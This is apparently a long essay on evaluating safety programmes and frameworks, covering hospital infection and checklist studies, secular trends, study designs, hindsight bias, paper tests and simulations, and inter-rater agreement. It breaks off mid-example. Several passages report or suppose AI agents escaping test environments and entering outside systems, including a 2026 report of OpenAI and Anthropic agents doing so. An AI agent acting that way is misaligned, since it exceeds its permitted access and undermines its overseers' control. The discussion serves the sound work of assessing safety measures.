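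England tried to repeat the Michigan result with a national programme, Matching Michigan, which ran from April 2009 to March 2011. *‘Matching Michigan’*, by Bion, Richardson and colleagues, reports data from 215 of the country's 223 intensive care units, covering 438,887 catheter-days. In adult units the rate fell 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48, which brought England level with Michigan.

The units had joined in four successive groups, so the evaluators could compare participating units with those still waiting. Infections were falling equally fast in both. The decline did not speed up after staff were trained. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell in parallel. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider long-term trend. In a simple before-and-after study, the same 60% fall would have looked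 like the programme's success.

No one knows how far the rate had fallen before the first units joined, because England had no national figures. The programme's clinical lead, Julian Bion, told Infection Control Today that English units had begun with about half the infection rate seen in Michigan. The Department of Health had also made much the same practices official policy in 2007, two years before the programme started. Much of the fall may therefore have happened before anyone began measuring it.

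Even the 60% fall may be overstated, because it compares the rate in the first group (3.7) with the rate in all the groups together (1.48). If the later groups had fewer infections to begin with, some of the fall comes from averaging over different units. In children's units the rate nearly halved, from 5.65 to 2.89, but with only 19 units, a change of that size could easily have been chance.

Measurement was uneven as well. Keystone had asked infection control staff from outside the intensive care units to report the rates, while English units received detailed guidance but chose their own method of collecting data. Bion and colleagues found that units varied widely in how often they took blood for culture, and a unit that takes fewer samples will find fewer infections. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes the standard national surveillance system that this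 variability later prompted.

The programme may still have helped. Each unit spent three to six months only collecting data before it received the rest of the programme. If counting infections makes staff more careful, that benefit began before the training, and looking for a change at the date of training would miss it. Units in the waiting groups also knew that their turn was coming, and may have changed their practice early. The English result therefore best supports the narrow claim that training added little in a country already pressing its hospitals to do the same things. That is compatible with the cluster trial, which tested the programme in a different setting.

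### When the control hospitals improve too

The Safer Patients Initiative, another British programme, tried to make whole hospitals safer by working on leadership, infection control, patient monitoring and care around surgery. It began with four hospitals, one in each country of the United Kingdom. *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* compared their results with those of 18 control hospitals. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) compared nine hospitals from the second phase with nine matched controls.

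Care improved in the nine participating hospitals, but it improved at a similar rate in the control hospitals. In both groups, nurses monitored vital signs more often, hospitals used far more soap and alcohol rub, the hospital infections *Clostridium difficile* and MRSA became much less common, and patients were more satisfied. Benning and colleagues remark that their conclusion could have been different without controls from the same period.

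Two of the results show how much judgement a controlled comparison still needs.

| | Control hospitals, before → after | Programme hospitals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia patients whose severity doctors scored as recommended | 1.9% → 21.4% | 2.0% → 41.7% |
| Deaths among the high-risk medical patients reviewed | 17.3% → 21.4% | 10.3% → 6.1% |

The programme hospitals were doing much better on pneumonia scoring by the end, but each figure comes from about 50 or 60 patients. The programme's estimated extra effect was to double the odds, with a range from 0.4 to 11.1 times, so the data are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. The lack of a significant difference mostly reflects the small sample.

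On deaths the difference did pass the usual statistical test, and it favoured the programme. Benning and colleagues did not believe it. Reviewers had judged fewer than 8% of the deaths avoidable, so even a programme that prevented every avoidable death would have brought the rate down from 10.3% to about 9.5%. The matched hospitals had also been far apart before the programme began, at 17.3% and 10.3%, which suggests that the patients differed. (One measure of staff opinion significantly favoured the controls, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Evaluators who test this many outcomes should expect a few strays.)

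Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, attribute large improvements in control hospitals to a "rising tide". The same public concern that leads some people to design a programme and others to commission a study of it also leads hospitals everywhere to start working on the problem in their own ways. By the time the study begins, the controls are improving too, and the programme has less left to fix. When the Safer Patients Initiative began, hospitals were already giving antibiotics before surgery correctly more than 94% of the time. The Health Foundation's *Safer Patients Initiative* (2011), a summary from the programme's funder, also notes that care was already good at the start, which left little room for improvement.

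A rising tide differs from spread to the control group because it reaches hospitals that have nothing to do with the study, and it can begin before anyone decides which hospitals will take part. Chen and colleagues list the evidence for one, from strongest to weakest:

1. National or regional data show a similar improvement across the whole health system.
2. Both groups in the study had started to improve before the programme began.
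3. Staff in both groups describe a strong motivation to improve.
4. Press articles and government reports show widespread concern about the problem.

Ruling out rival explanations also strengthens the case. In the Safer Patients Initiative, the evaluators chose the controls afterwards and took much of the data from old case notes, so control hospitals could not have known that they were controls. Chen and colleagues therefore think that spread from the participants is very unlikely. Clay-Williams and colleagues rated the same evaluation as having a high risk of contamination, but by that they meant similar safety programmes running at the same time, which is the same thing as the rising tide.

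Randomisation can't stop control hospitals from changing, so a trial compares the programme with whatever the controls are doing at the time. MERIT, a cluster randomised trial of emergency teams for patients who suddenly get worse, counted unexpected deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care. An earlier study had put these at 26 per 1,000 admissions, but the two groups in MERIT started at 6.6 and 7.1. Both then improved, the hospitals with the new teams by 0.39 and the controls by 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The control hospitals had agreed not to publicise the idea internally, but a national registry showed that such teams were spreading anyway.

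The rising tide could become an excuse for any disappointing result. Chen and colleagues admit that nobody can prove it beyond dispute. The last item on their list, which all four of their case studies meet, is weak evidence. Programmes usually begin in response to public concern, so worried press articles are likely to exist whether or not a tide explains the result.

A general trend of improvement can explain why the controls improved, but it doesn't show that the programme would have worked without the trend. A useless programme in an improving system would produce the same parallel lines, so telling the two possibilities apart requires a trial somewhere without the trend. Some programmes do have an effect beyond the trend. In one controlled study of training for operating room teams, deaths fell by 7% a year in the control hospitals and significantly more in the trained hospitals.

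### Designs that repair part of the gap

Matching Michigan had a staggered rollout, or stepped wedge, a design evaluators use when everyone will eventually get a programme. Groups join at different dates, and those still waiting act as controls. Suppose that infections are falling by 20% a year everywhere and that the programme cuts them by a further 25%.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
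| Group 1, joins at the start of year 2 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| Group 2, joins at the start of year 3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.92 |

A before-and-after comparison shows a cut of 40% in either group (from 4.0 to 2.4, or from 3.2 to 1.92), because it combines the effect of the programme with the trend. Comparing the groups in year 2 gives 2.4 against 3.2, a cut of 25%, which is the programme's true effect. In year 3 nobody is still waiting for the programme, so the design cannot measure effects that take two years to appear.

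The evaluator needs figures for every group, using the same definitions throughout, from before the first group joins until after the last one has. The order of joining should also be unrelated to how safe the groups are, and a lottery is the best way to arrange that. England did not use a lottery, so if the keenest units went first, they might have been improving faster for reasons unrelated to joining.

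A single organisation with no controls can use an interrupted time series instead. The evaluator takes many measurements before and after the framework starts at time T, and fits

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ

where Yₜ is the outcome at time t, and Dₜ is 0 before the framework starts and 1 afterwards. The trend before the start is β₁. Any sudden jump at the start is β₂, and β₃ is the change in the trend from then on. The counterfactual is the old line, extended past T as if nothing had happened.

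This method accounts for a secular trend as long as the trend would have continued in a straight line. It cannot separate the framework's effect from that of another reform in the same month, and a run of bad results just before adoption will tilt the old line upwards and make the framework look better than it is. It also needs a lot of data. *Evaluation of an antibiotic stewardship program for promoting rational antibiotic use*, from an intensive care unit in China, estimated that hospital stays shortened by 0.64 days at the start of the programme, with a 95% range from a drop of 4.02 days to a rise of 2.74. The heart hospital in Pakistan published yearly death figures for only two years before its certificate, and a straight line will fit any two points perfectly.

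Synthetic control builds the missing comparison from several organisations. The evaluator looks for a weighted average of non-adopters' outcomes that followed the same path as the adopter's before the framework began, then tracks that average afterwards.

| Infection rate | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4, after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Hospital X | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
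| Hospital Y | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Half X, half Y | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The average of X and Y matches the adopter exactly for three years, although neither is a good control alone. That average then reaches 3.5, so the estimated effect is a cut of 0.5, whereas a before-and-after comparison would give 1.0. The method needs long records for the adopter and for a pool of similar organisations unaffected by the framework. In practice, three years and two hospitals would be too little data, because a match that close could be luck.

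All three designs lack the data to assess a framework's effect on rare catastrophes. If no company has had a catastrophe, every company's record is zero throughout. Any weighted average of the other companies then matches the adopter perfectly, so the choice of weights is arbitrary. An interrupted time series would project zero catastrophes after adoption, and no framework can improve on that.

### Four answers about one checklist

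The World Health Organization introduced a surgical safety checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. It is cheap and thousands of hospitals use it, so researchers have studied it in many ways.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after hospitals in eight countries introduced the surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) did the same across Ontario, with more than 200,000 operations. A Norwegian trial published in 2015 introduced the checklist in stages, in random order. A Scottish study published in 2019 used hospital records from 2000 to 2014 to compare the trend in deaths among surgical patients with the trend among patients who had no surgery. The figures here come from two reviews, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (de Jager,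 McKenna and colleagues, 2016) and *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024).

| Study | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes, eight countries | Before and after | 1.5% → 0.8% | 11.0% → 7.0% |
| Urbach, Ontario | Before and after | 0.71% → 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% → 3.82%, not significant |
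| Norway | Staggered rollout in random order | 1.6% → 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% → 11.5% |
| Scotland | Surgical against non-surgical trend | Relative fall of 36.6% | – |

Among the four studies, weaker designs did not consistently give more favorable results than stronger ones. The study with the largest fall in deaths and the study with almost no change used the same basic design. The Norwegian trial, which has the best protection against bias, found a large drop in complications.

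In the study by Haynes and colleagues, local study teams introduced the checklist with lectures and direct guidance, whereas only some Ontario hospitals ran training. The settings also differed. de Jager and colleagues break the 2009 result down by country and find no significant changes in five of the eight, including the United States, Canada and India. Deaths fell significantly in Jordan and the Philippines. The average of 47% fewer deaths is therefore a poor forecast for a hospital in Toronto. The three studies also seem to have counted different complications in different patients, since their baseline complication rates were about 4%, 11% and 20%.

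Scotland's surgical death rate was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before hospitals introduced the checklist, by 0.069 a year while they were introducing it, and by 0.019 a year afterwards. Non-surgical patients had no such improvement, so a trend affecting hospital patients in general can't explain the change. Another change that affected only surgery could, and Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme. The figures are therefore better evidence for the programme as a whole than for the checklist alone.

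Patients at Auckland City Hospital spent on average one more day alive and out of hospital after the checklist was introduced than before. But outcomes there were improving from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the checklist.

Comparing patients within a hospital brings self-selection back. In five English hospitals, 16.9% of patients had complications when staff left the checklist incomplete and 11.2% when they finished it. The researchers calculated that finishing it every time could prevent 14% of complications. But the study included emergency operations, and a team trying to stop a patient's bleeding may leave the checklist unfinished. The patient's condition could then explain both the incomplete checklist and the complications. Adjusting for emergencies helps only to the extent that hospital records capture how severe each one was.

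Controls can also reverse a conclusion. In another English study, which combined the checklist with teamwork training, complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8%. Complications in the control group fell slightly over the same period, from 27.1% to 25.7%, which makes it less likely that the rise was due to a bad year for the hospital.

Only four of the 25 studies that de Jager and colleagues collected had a control group from the same period. Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 studies that measured them, and deaths in four of 18. The reviewers thought trends, confounding and selective publication might explain many of the gains. This seems right for the literature as a whole, but too pessimistic about complications, given the Norwegian trial. The evidence on deaths is weaker and varies a good deal with the hospital's location.

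Later writers often forget what kind of study a number came from. *Surgical checklists* restates the 2009 before-and-after figure as a reduction in deaths that the checklist "has been shown" to cause. Qaiser and colleagues say that randomisation was well executed in both the 2009 study and the Ontario study, though their own table lists them as before-and-after studies. They conclude that the checklist significantly reduces deaths. Anyone who reads only that conclusion will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

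### Why counting AI incidents doesn't rank the frameworks

In 2026 AI agents from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, entered outside systems during testing. Counting the incidents at each company would not reliably show which has the best safety framework. The count would compare only companies that have adopted a framework, with no baseline and no agreed measure of exposure, and it would have most of the biases that hospital researchers have spent twenty years trying to remove.

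Two invented companies show how far wrong such a count could go.

| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents that happened | 5 | 5 |
| Incidents the company detected | 4 | 2 |
| Incidents it disclosed | 4 | 1 |
| Incidents per million runs | 5 | 50 |

P has disclosed four incidents and Q one, but P's agents are one-tenth as likely as Q's to break out on any given run. Outsiders see only the disclosed incidents, and they can't work out the breakout rates without knowing how much each company tests, how closely it watches its agents and what it chooses to publish.

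Even the number of test runs would be a crude measure of how much opportunity agents had to cause an incident. An agent with internet access and a hacking task has far more opportunity to enter someone else's system than an agent summarising documents. A framework that demands hard tests of dangerous abilities will create more of these opportunities, while a company that never runs such tests will have no incidents from them. A stricter framework could therefore produce more incidents in testing and fewer after release.

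Ordinary cyber security has had the same trouble with incident records for years. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) notes that organisations under-report incidents and label them inconsistently, and that one of the two public collections it used contains too many well-known incidents. A skewed collection can still be useful for sorting incidents into themes, as the paper does, but ranking companies requires accurate incident rates. The paper also reports that, in a group of 15 organisations, those that used the paper's risk-scoring method had fewer incidents and responded faster. It rightly calls this preliminary support, since organisations that adopt a new security method may already be more careful than others.

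Incidents at different companies may share a single cause. When companies use the same contractor to run their tests, one mistake in the contractor's set-up can let agents from all of them escape the test environment. A tally of incidents would then record a failure for each company's framework, although the mistake was the contractor's. It might be reasonable to count the lack of checks on the contractor against each framework, but a company that hired a different contractor that month would have no failure recorded, even if it checks its contractors no better.

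## Testing a framework on failures that have already happened

People who cannot wait decades for outcomes, or find a fair control group, often test a framework on past accidents. They apply it to the accidents on paper and argue that it would have prevented most of them. A small team can do this in a few weeks. The result substitutes for the missing control case, but it comes from the analyst's own reasoning about what would have happened.

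### How the paper test works

The analyst has four things to do:

1. Choose the past failures.
2. Identify what caused each one.
3. Match the causes to the framework's measures.
4. Judge whether those measures would have acted in time.

The choice of cases can determine the result before the analysis starts. Suppose an industry has had 30 serious accidents and a framework addresses the causes of 15. An analyst who tests the framework on ten of those 15 will report a perfect score. This can happen unintentionally, because the accidents people remember best are often the ones that inspired the framework. Hospitals choose incidents to investigate mainly by how badly the patient was harmed, according to *Safety analysis over time* (Vincent, Carthey and colleagues, 2017), but the worst outcomes do not always reveal the most about how a hospital works.

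The causes an analyst finds depend on how far back they look. Vincent and colleagues give the illustrative case of a psychiatric patient who died of a cardiac arrest on a hospital ward. The hospital investigated her care from admission to death and found that it had been good. But her notes for the previous four years recorded palpitations, worries about her antipsychotic drug's effect on her heart, and repeated requests for a different one. If the analysis starts at admission, a framework for safer wards has nothing to correct. A framework that makes doctors act on reported side effects seems to prevent the death, but only if the analysis starts four years earlier.

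They also depend on the method of analysis. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us*, reviewed 73 studies that used one of four methods. In the most popular, analysts sort errors into a fixed set of categories, from unsafe acts up to organisational influences. In another, they draw the system as a set of controls and look for the ones that failed. An analyst with a category for poor supervision will probably find some poor supervision. (Two analysts with the same categories may still disagree, which is a question of inter-rater agreement.)

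Vague measures are the easiest to match to causes of failure. A rule that a company must "manage supplier risks appropriately" matches any failure involving a supplier.

Judging whether the measure would have worked is harder. The measure has to apply to the case, staff have to carry it out, they have to find the problem before the failure, somebody with authority has to act, and the action has to work. If each of these has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones went well, the chance that all five happen is

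0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

An analyst who matches all ten failures to a measure will be tempted to report ten prevented, when the best estimate is about three.

Hospital investigators make the same judgement when they recommend a change to prevent a repeat incident, and they seldom find out whether they were right. For the thesis *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, Lea (2025) reviewed research on such recommendations and found no study that comprehensively reported how often incidents recurred. Vincent and colleagues cite an analysis of 302 investigations in which investigators usually recommended more training and firmer enforcement of existing policy, but the same types of event kept happening in the same organisation.

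### What knowing the ending does to judgement

Everyone who takes part in a paper test knows that the cases ended badly. One effect is hindsight bias, the tendency, once we know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. People read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible endings. Some were told no ending, and others were told that a particular one had happened, whether or not it had. All of them then judged how likely each ending had been, given the account. Those told no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. Knowing the ending also changed which facts in the account people thought were relevant, and they were largely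 unaware of its influence.

An analyst in a paper test has to make both of these judgements, how visible the danger was and which facts in the file were warnings. Real files may make the bias worse than short experimental accounts do. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, a study of doctors in acute care, points out that someone who knows the patient did badly can search a full record for confirmation, such as an odd heart trace that would have meant little at the time.

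Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge a decision by its result even when the person who made it could not have known that result. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates rated medical decisions and gambles. In one scenario, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students had all the information that the physician had. Although students in the first study saw both the good and the bad outcome, almost half of them rated a decision more highly when it turned out well, and only a handful did the reverse.

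That study had only 20 subjects. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people, each of whom saw one outcome, and found the bias again. The participants also said that outcomes should not affect such judgements.

Professionals also judge decisions by how they turned out. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors marked diagnostic decisions in six written cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. The supervisors gave an average mark of 6.26 out of ten when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A mark of 5 or less meant that the trainee's work was inadequate.

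Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to a paper test, in *Investigators are human too*. They wrote accounts of three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation, and varied only the harm to the patient. The 212 participants were members of the public, healthcare staff and 41 people with expertise in patient safety. Each read all three accounts, one with each level of harm, and gave ratings from 1 to 5.

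| Average rating | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility for the incident | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| How avoidable it was | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |

When the patient died, people blamed staff slightly more, by about a quarter of a point, and were much keener to investigate. Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces the bias but does not remove it. Experts did hold staff less responsible on average, but that average combines all three outcomes, so it does not show that the outcome influenced them less. The number of experts who made a punitive recommendation rose from six after little or no harm to ten after a death. In the public group it rose from 25 to 34 out of 100, a smaller proportional increase. There were too few experts to tell which group the outcome influenced more.

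Avoidability matters most here, because analysts in a paper test judge whether somebody could have avoided the failure. Participants rated avoidability at about 4 out of 5 however badly the patient fared. This does not rule out hindsight bias, because every participant knew that an incident had happened and had read what investigators found. Nobody rated the same events presented as an ordinary day on the ward. If hindsight inflated all the scores equally, which Lea and colleagues think possible but did not test, analysts would have to be unaware that anything had gone wrong, and hiding only the severity from them would not help.

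### Warning signs in projects that went well

Even an analyst with perfect judgement can go wrong by looking only at failures. Suppose ten projects in an industry failed, and nine of them were behind schedule. A framework that halts late projects for a safety review would seem to cover 90% of failures. But the analyst also needs to know how many of the 1,000 projects that finished without trouble were behind schedule, because the framework would have halted those too.

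| | Failed | Uneventful |
|---|---|---|
| Behind schedule | 9 | 900 |
| On schedule | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 10 | 1,000 |

Late projects failed 9 times in 909, and projects on schedule failed once in 101, so both failed at the same rate of about 1%. Lateness was equally common among projects that failed and projects that didn't, at 90% of each. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.9, or 1, and learning that a project is late should not change the estimate of its danger. The framework would halt all 909 late projects, though they were no more likely to fail than the rest.

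If only 100 of the uneventful projects had been late, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9/0.1, or 9. Late projects would fail 8% of the time and the others 0.1% of the time. A rule about schedules would then identify dangerous projects fairly well, though lateness might still be a symptom of a deeper problem that a review would miss. The ten accident reports would be identical in both industries, so an analyst could not tell from them which industry they came from, however carefully they were read.

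Accident research usually leaves out cases where no accident happened. Hulme and colleagues, for example, reviewed 73 studies of documented accidents and excluded analyses of ordinary work without an accident. That is reasonable in a review of accident analysis, but the studies cannot show how often the same factors are present when no accident happens. Vincent and colleagues want hospitals to study success and recovery as well as failure.

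Reviewers can examine successes in the same way as failures. In *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care*, reviewers put a small number of survivors through the same process as the patients who died. They excluded 52 of 352 cases because records were missing or incomplete. Missing records are likely to be a bigger problem for industry projects that went well, since nobody interviews the staff or saves their emails. A warning sign may then seem rare among successes only because nobody recorded it.

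### Fitting the framework to its own cases

Many frameworks are built by adding a rule after each failure. This is a sensible way to write a framework, but the same failures cannot then be used to test it.

Suppose failures have 20 equally common causes, and a framework's designers write a perfect rule for each cause they find in ten past failures. Tested on those ten, the framework scores ten out of ten. The chance that a new failure has a cause that appeared among the ten is

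1 − (19/20)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

so it would address about four of the next ten. Nothing about the first score hints at the second. In the same way, OpenAI's rewritten framework will presumably address the break-in at Hugging Face that helped to prompt the rewriting. A finding that the new rules would have stopped the break-in would say little about the next incident.

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026), a paper on software failures, shows how to claim no more than such evidence supports. It describes an automatic check that was meant to block faulty software from release. For about two weeks the check reported a pass, even though one part of it had run neither of its two tests and another had run only six of eight, because it counted only the violations it had detected. Jeon found eight more cases in which somebody took a description of a system as proof of its state, and derived rules from them. A single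 query, command or comparison was enough to expose seven of the nine.

Jeon acknowledges that the structure was "fitted to cases already known" and that there is no basis for saying it predicts failures nobody has seen. The question that would have exposed each case is a matter of interpretation, and other questions were possible. Jeon also did not record how many systems had been examined and found free of the problem, so the nine cases cannot show how common it is. To find out, people who are not looking for a particular result would have to examine a set of systems chosen in advance, and record the systems without the problem as carefully as those with it.

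The ease of the checks calls for the same caution. A query takes little effort for someone who already knows which one to run, but an engineer who did not know where the fault was might have needed hundreds. According to Jeon, nobody had thought a check was needed, so effort was never the obstacle. A framework would therefore have had to give engineers a reason to check, and identifying the right query afterward does not show that it would have.

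The paper also describes a safeguard that would have passed a test on paper. Jeon wrote a script to scan changes for identifying details before saving them, and stored it with the project. An analyst reading the project's files would have credited the script with stopping leaks, but it had never run automatically on Jeon's copy because a setting was missing. Jeon counts eleven instances of the error the paper describes during the work, several of them in tools built to prevent it.

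Engineers can sometimes rerun a software failure, but organisations can't rerun theirs. An airline, for example, cannot repeat the month before a crash with new managers. After Jeon repaired the release check, it failed on the same six tests out of eight that it had been passing for two weeks. This is much better evidence than an argument on paper, because the repaired check ran under the old conditions and gave a different result. However, it is evidence only about a known failure.

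### Generous readings and literal ones

The person who tests two frameworks on paper usually prefers one of them. Suppose a contractor misconfigures a test environment and an AI agent escapes from it. Framework A requires the company to "assess third-party risks". Framework B requires engineers to review network permissions every quarter, and the next review was a month away when the agent escaped.

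Analysts can defend either framework by imagining it in the hands of excellent staff and the other in the hands of people who do the minimum. An analyst who favours A can say that a proper assessment would have found the contractor's mistake, while B's review would have come too late. One who favours B can say that any competent engineer would have brought the review forward for a new environment, while A's assessment might have been just a form that the contractor filled in.

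Testing frameworks on past failures puts specific frameworks at the greatest disadvantage. Framework B specifies a date and a task, so an analyst can find a failure that falls just outside them. Nobody can show that framework A's assessment would have missed anything, because A doesn't specify what the assessment includes.

### A fairer version

Most of these faults have a remedy, and an organisation can apply them together:

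- Use cases that neither framework's designers had seen, such as failures that happened after both were published.
- Include projects that went well, chosen by the same rule and described in the same detail.
- End every case file before the outcome, and do not tell the analysts how it turned out.
- Write down in advance what counts as a cause, a match and a timely warning.
- Have the same analysts apply both frameworks by the same rules.

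Suppose analysts do this for 20 failures and 20 uneventful projects, and record whether each framework would have required someone to stop or change the project.

| Projects stopped or changed | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Of 20 that failed | 16 | 12 |
| Of 20 that went well | 14 | 4 |

Framework A flags 80% of the failures and B flags 60%, so A looks better when tested only on failures. But A also flags 70% of the projects that went well, compared with 20% for B, so its likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, while B's is 3. In an industry with 1,000 projects and ten failures, A would flag eight of the failures and 693 harmless projects, while B would flag six and 198. Whether two more warnings are worth almost 500 more interruptions depends on how bad the failures are. They might be if the failures are catastrophic and reviewers can still take the warnings seriously after so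 many false alarms.

The failures that matter most are rare, so there are few unseen cases to test a framework on. If a framework addresses seven of ten new failures, the 95% confidence interval for its true coverage is about 35% to 93%. Waiting for more failures would be slow, though near misses might add some cases.

Blinding is also difficult. Analysts will recognise a famous accident from a few details, and removing those details may remove the evidence. Lea and colleagues list blinding among the methods that researchers still need to test in safety investigations. Where blinding is impractical, organisers can measure how much the ending affects analysts' judgments. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors a case based on a real one with three different endings: a suicide, a homicide or no adverse incident.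 If analysts given cases like these say that a framework would have led to intervention before the homicide but not before the uneventful ending, the ending is affecting their judgment, because everything before it is the same.

A paper test that follows all these rules supports the claim that a framework addresses known causes of failure, and perhaps that it does so better than a rival. To find out whether staff carry out the measures, analysts need records from organisations that use the framework. They also need process tracing, a method of looking for the evidence that each step would have left.

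### Simulated reruns

A past disaster is only one way events could have gone. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) makes this point to actuaries, who usually treat the loss record as fixed. A computer can generate thousands of alternative histories and expose each framework to the same problems. How much this substitute for the missing experiment proves depends on where the programmers got their assumptions about each framework's effect.

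Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, used a simulation to compare ways of governing AI agents in hospitals. Their own framework, Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM), has five layers of control, including a register of agents, limits on access to patient data, and automatic removal of an agent's credentials when the agent is retired. They compared it with no governance, with a register alone, and with a simplified version of the general AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. They invented three hospitals and simulated six months at each one 1,000 times under each of the four conditions, for 12,000 runs in all. The simulation randomly generated seven kinds of problem, such as an agent whose owner has left or one that reads more patient data than it needs.

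UALM had the best results on all seven measures. The medium-sized hospital had 0.12 incidents per agent per month under UALM and 0.24 under the NIST version. All 105 comparisons between conditions were statistically significant.

But Prakash and colleagues chose the detection rates that produced this advantage. They gave UALM a rate of 78–92% and the NIST version 25–50%, and they state that all the detection rates were assumptions. They then report "observed" detection of 62–74% for UALM, which is roughly the assumed range multiplied by another assumption, that UALM starts at 50% of its full effect and reaches 97% by the sixth month. The average over the six months is 78%, which turns 78–92% into 61–72%. Most of the small remaining gap arises because the hospitals gain agents over time, so more of the problems occur in the later months, when UALM is more effective.

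A much simpler model shows why the detection rates guaranteed the result. Suppose 100 problems arise and every undetected one becomes an incident. If UALM detects 85% of them and its rival detects 40%, UALM has 15 incidents and the rival has 60, so UALM has 75% fewer. Swapping the two rates would give the rival 75% fewer incidents instead.

Running the program more times adds no evidence about hospitals, because more runs can't show whether the assumed detection rates are right. With 1,000 runs per condition, a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation already passes the usual significance test, and with 10,000 runs it passes easily. Passing means that the difference in the program's output is unlikely to be a fluke of the random numbers.

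Prakash and colleagues also tested whether their result was robust by varying how often trouble arose and how fast the hospitals added agents. UALM still cut incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. In the simple model, 150 problems instead of 100 would give 22.5 incidents against 90, which is again 75% fewer, because changing how much trouble arises affects every framework alike. The frameworks differ in their detection rates, and none of the reported checks varied those.

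The study did vary how fully a hospital adopts UALM, and this is its more useful part. When adoption stalled at about 74% of full effect, incidents in the medium-sized hospital rose from 0.111 to 0.186 per agent per month. A 60% reduction to 0.111 implies about 0.28 incidents with no governance, so stalling would have erased a little under half of the benefit, not the roughly 80% given in the abstract.

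In the methods section, Prakash and colleagues accurately describe their results as "model-based projections rather than observed performance". Later they wrongly call the same simulation an empirical evaluation. It shows that hospitals that use UALM will have fewer incidents if UALM detects far more problems than the NIST framework.

A simulation can still be worth running when its inputs are guesses, because it shows which guesses matter. In the simple model, UALM loses its lead over a fully adopted rival if its adoption stays below 40/85, or about 47%. A hospital that doubts it can reach that level has a reason to hesitate, even if the simulation favours UALM overall. A bad result can also be more informative than a good one. If a framework does worse than its rival even under assumptions chosen to favour it, its supporters have to give up either the claim that it is better or the model.

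Better inputs would make the comparison informative. A hospital could plant 50 harmless faults, such as test agents with no owner, in departments that use each framework, and count how many the staff find within a month. A simulation could then use the measured detection rates to estimate what would happen with more agents or over a longer period.

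## What agreement between raters shows

Testing a framework on a past failure requires deciding what caused the failure, and two people who read the same accident report may decide differently. The usual check is to measure inter-rater agreement, the degree to which people who independently apply the same categories or scores reach the same result. This takes only some case files and a second reader, so the designers of a new framework can report agreement long before they have any record of outcomes.

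### Subtracting chance

Suppose two raters read 100 incident reports and answer one question about each: did poor supervision contribute? They will sometimes agree by luck. If both tossed a coin for every answer, they would agree on about half the incidents without reading a page. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual version for two raters, is

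κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree. The chance term pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall mix of answers but handed them out at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In a balanced set of incidents, the answers might look like this.

| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no | Total |
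|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Rater 1: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The raters agree on 80 incidents, so pₒ is 0.80. Each says yes half the time, so pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Now suppose the incidents come from an industry where supervision is poor almost everywhere, which gives a lopsided set.

| | Rater 2: yes | Rater 2: no | Total |
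|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: yes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater 1: no | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

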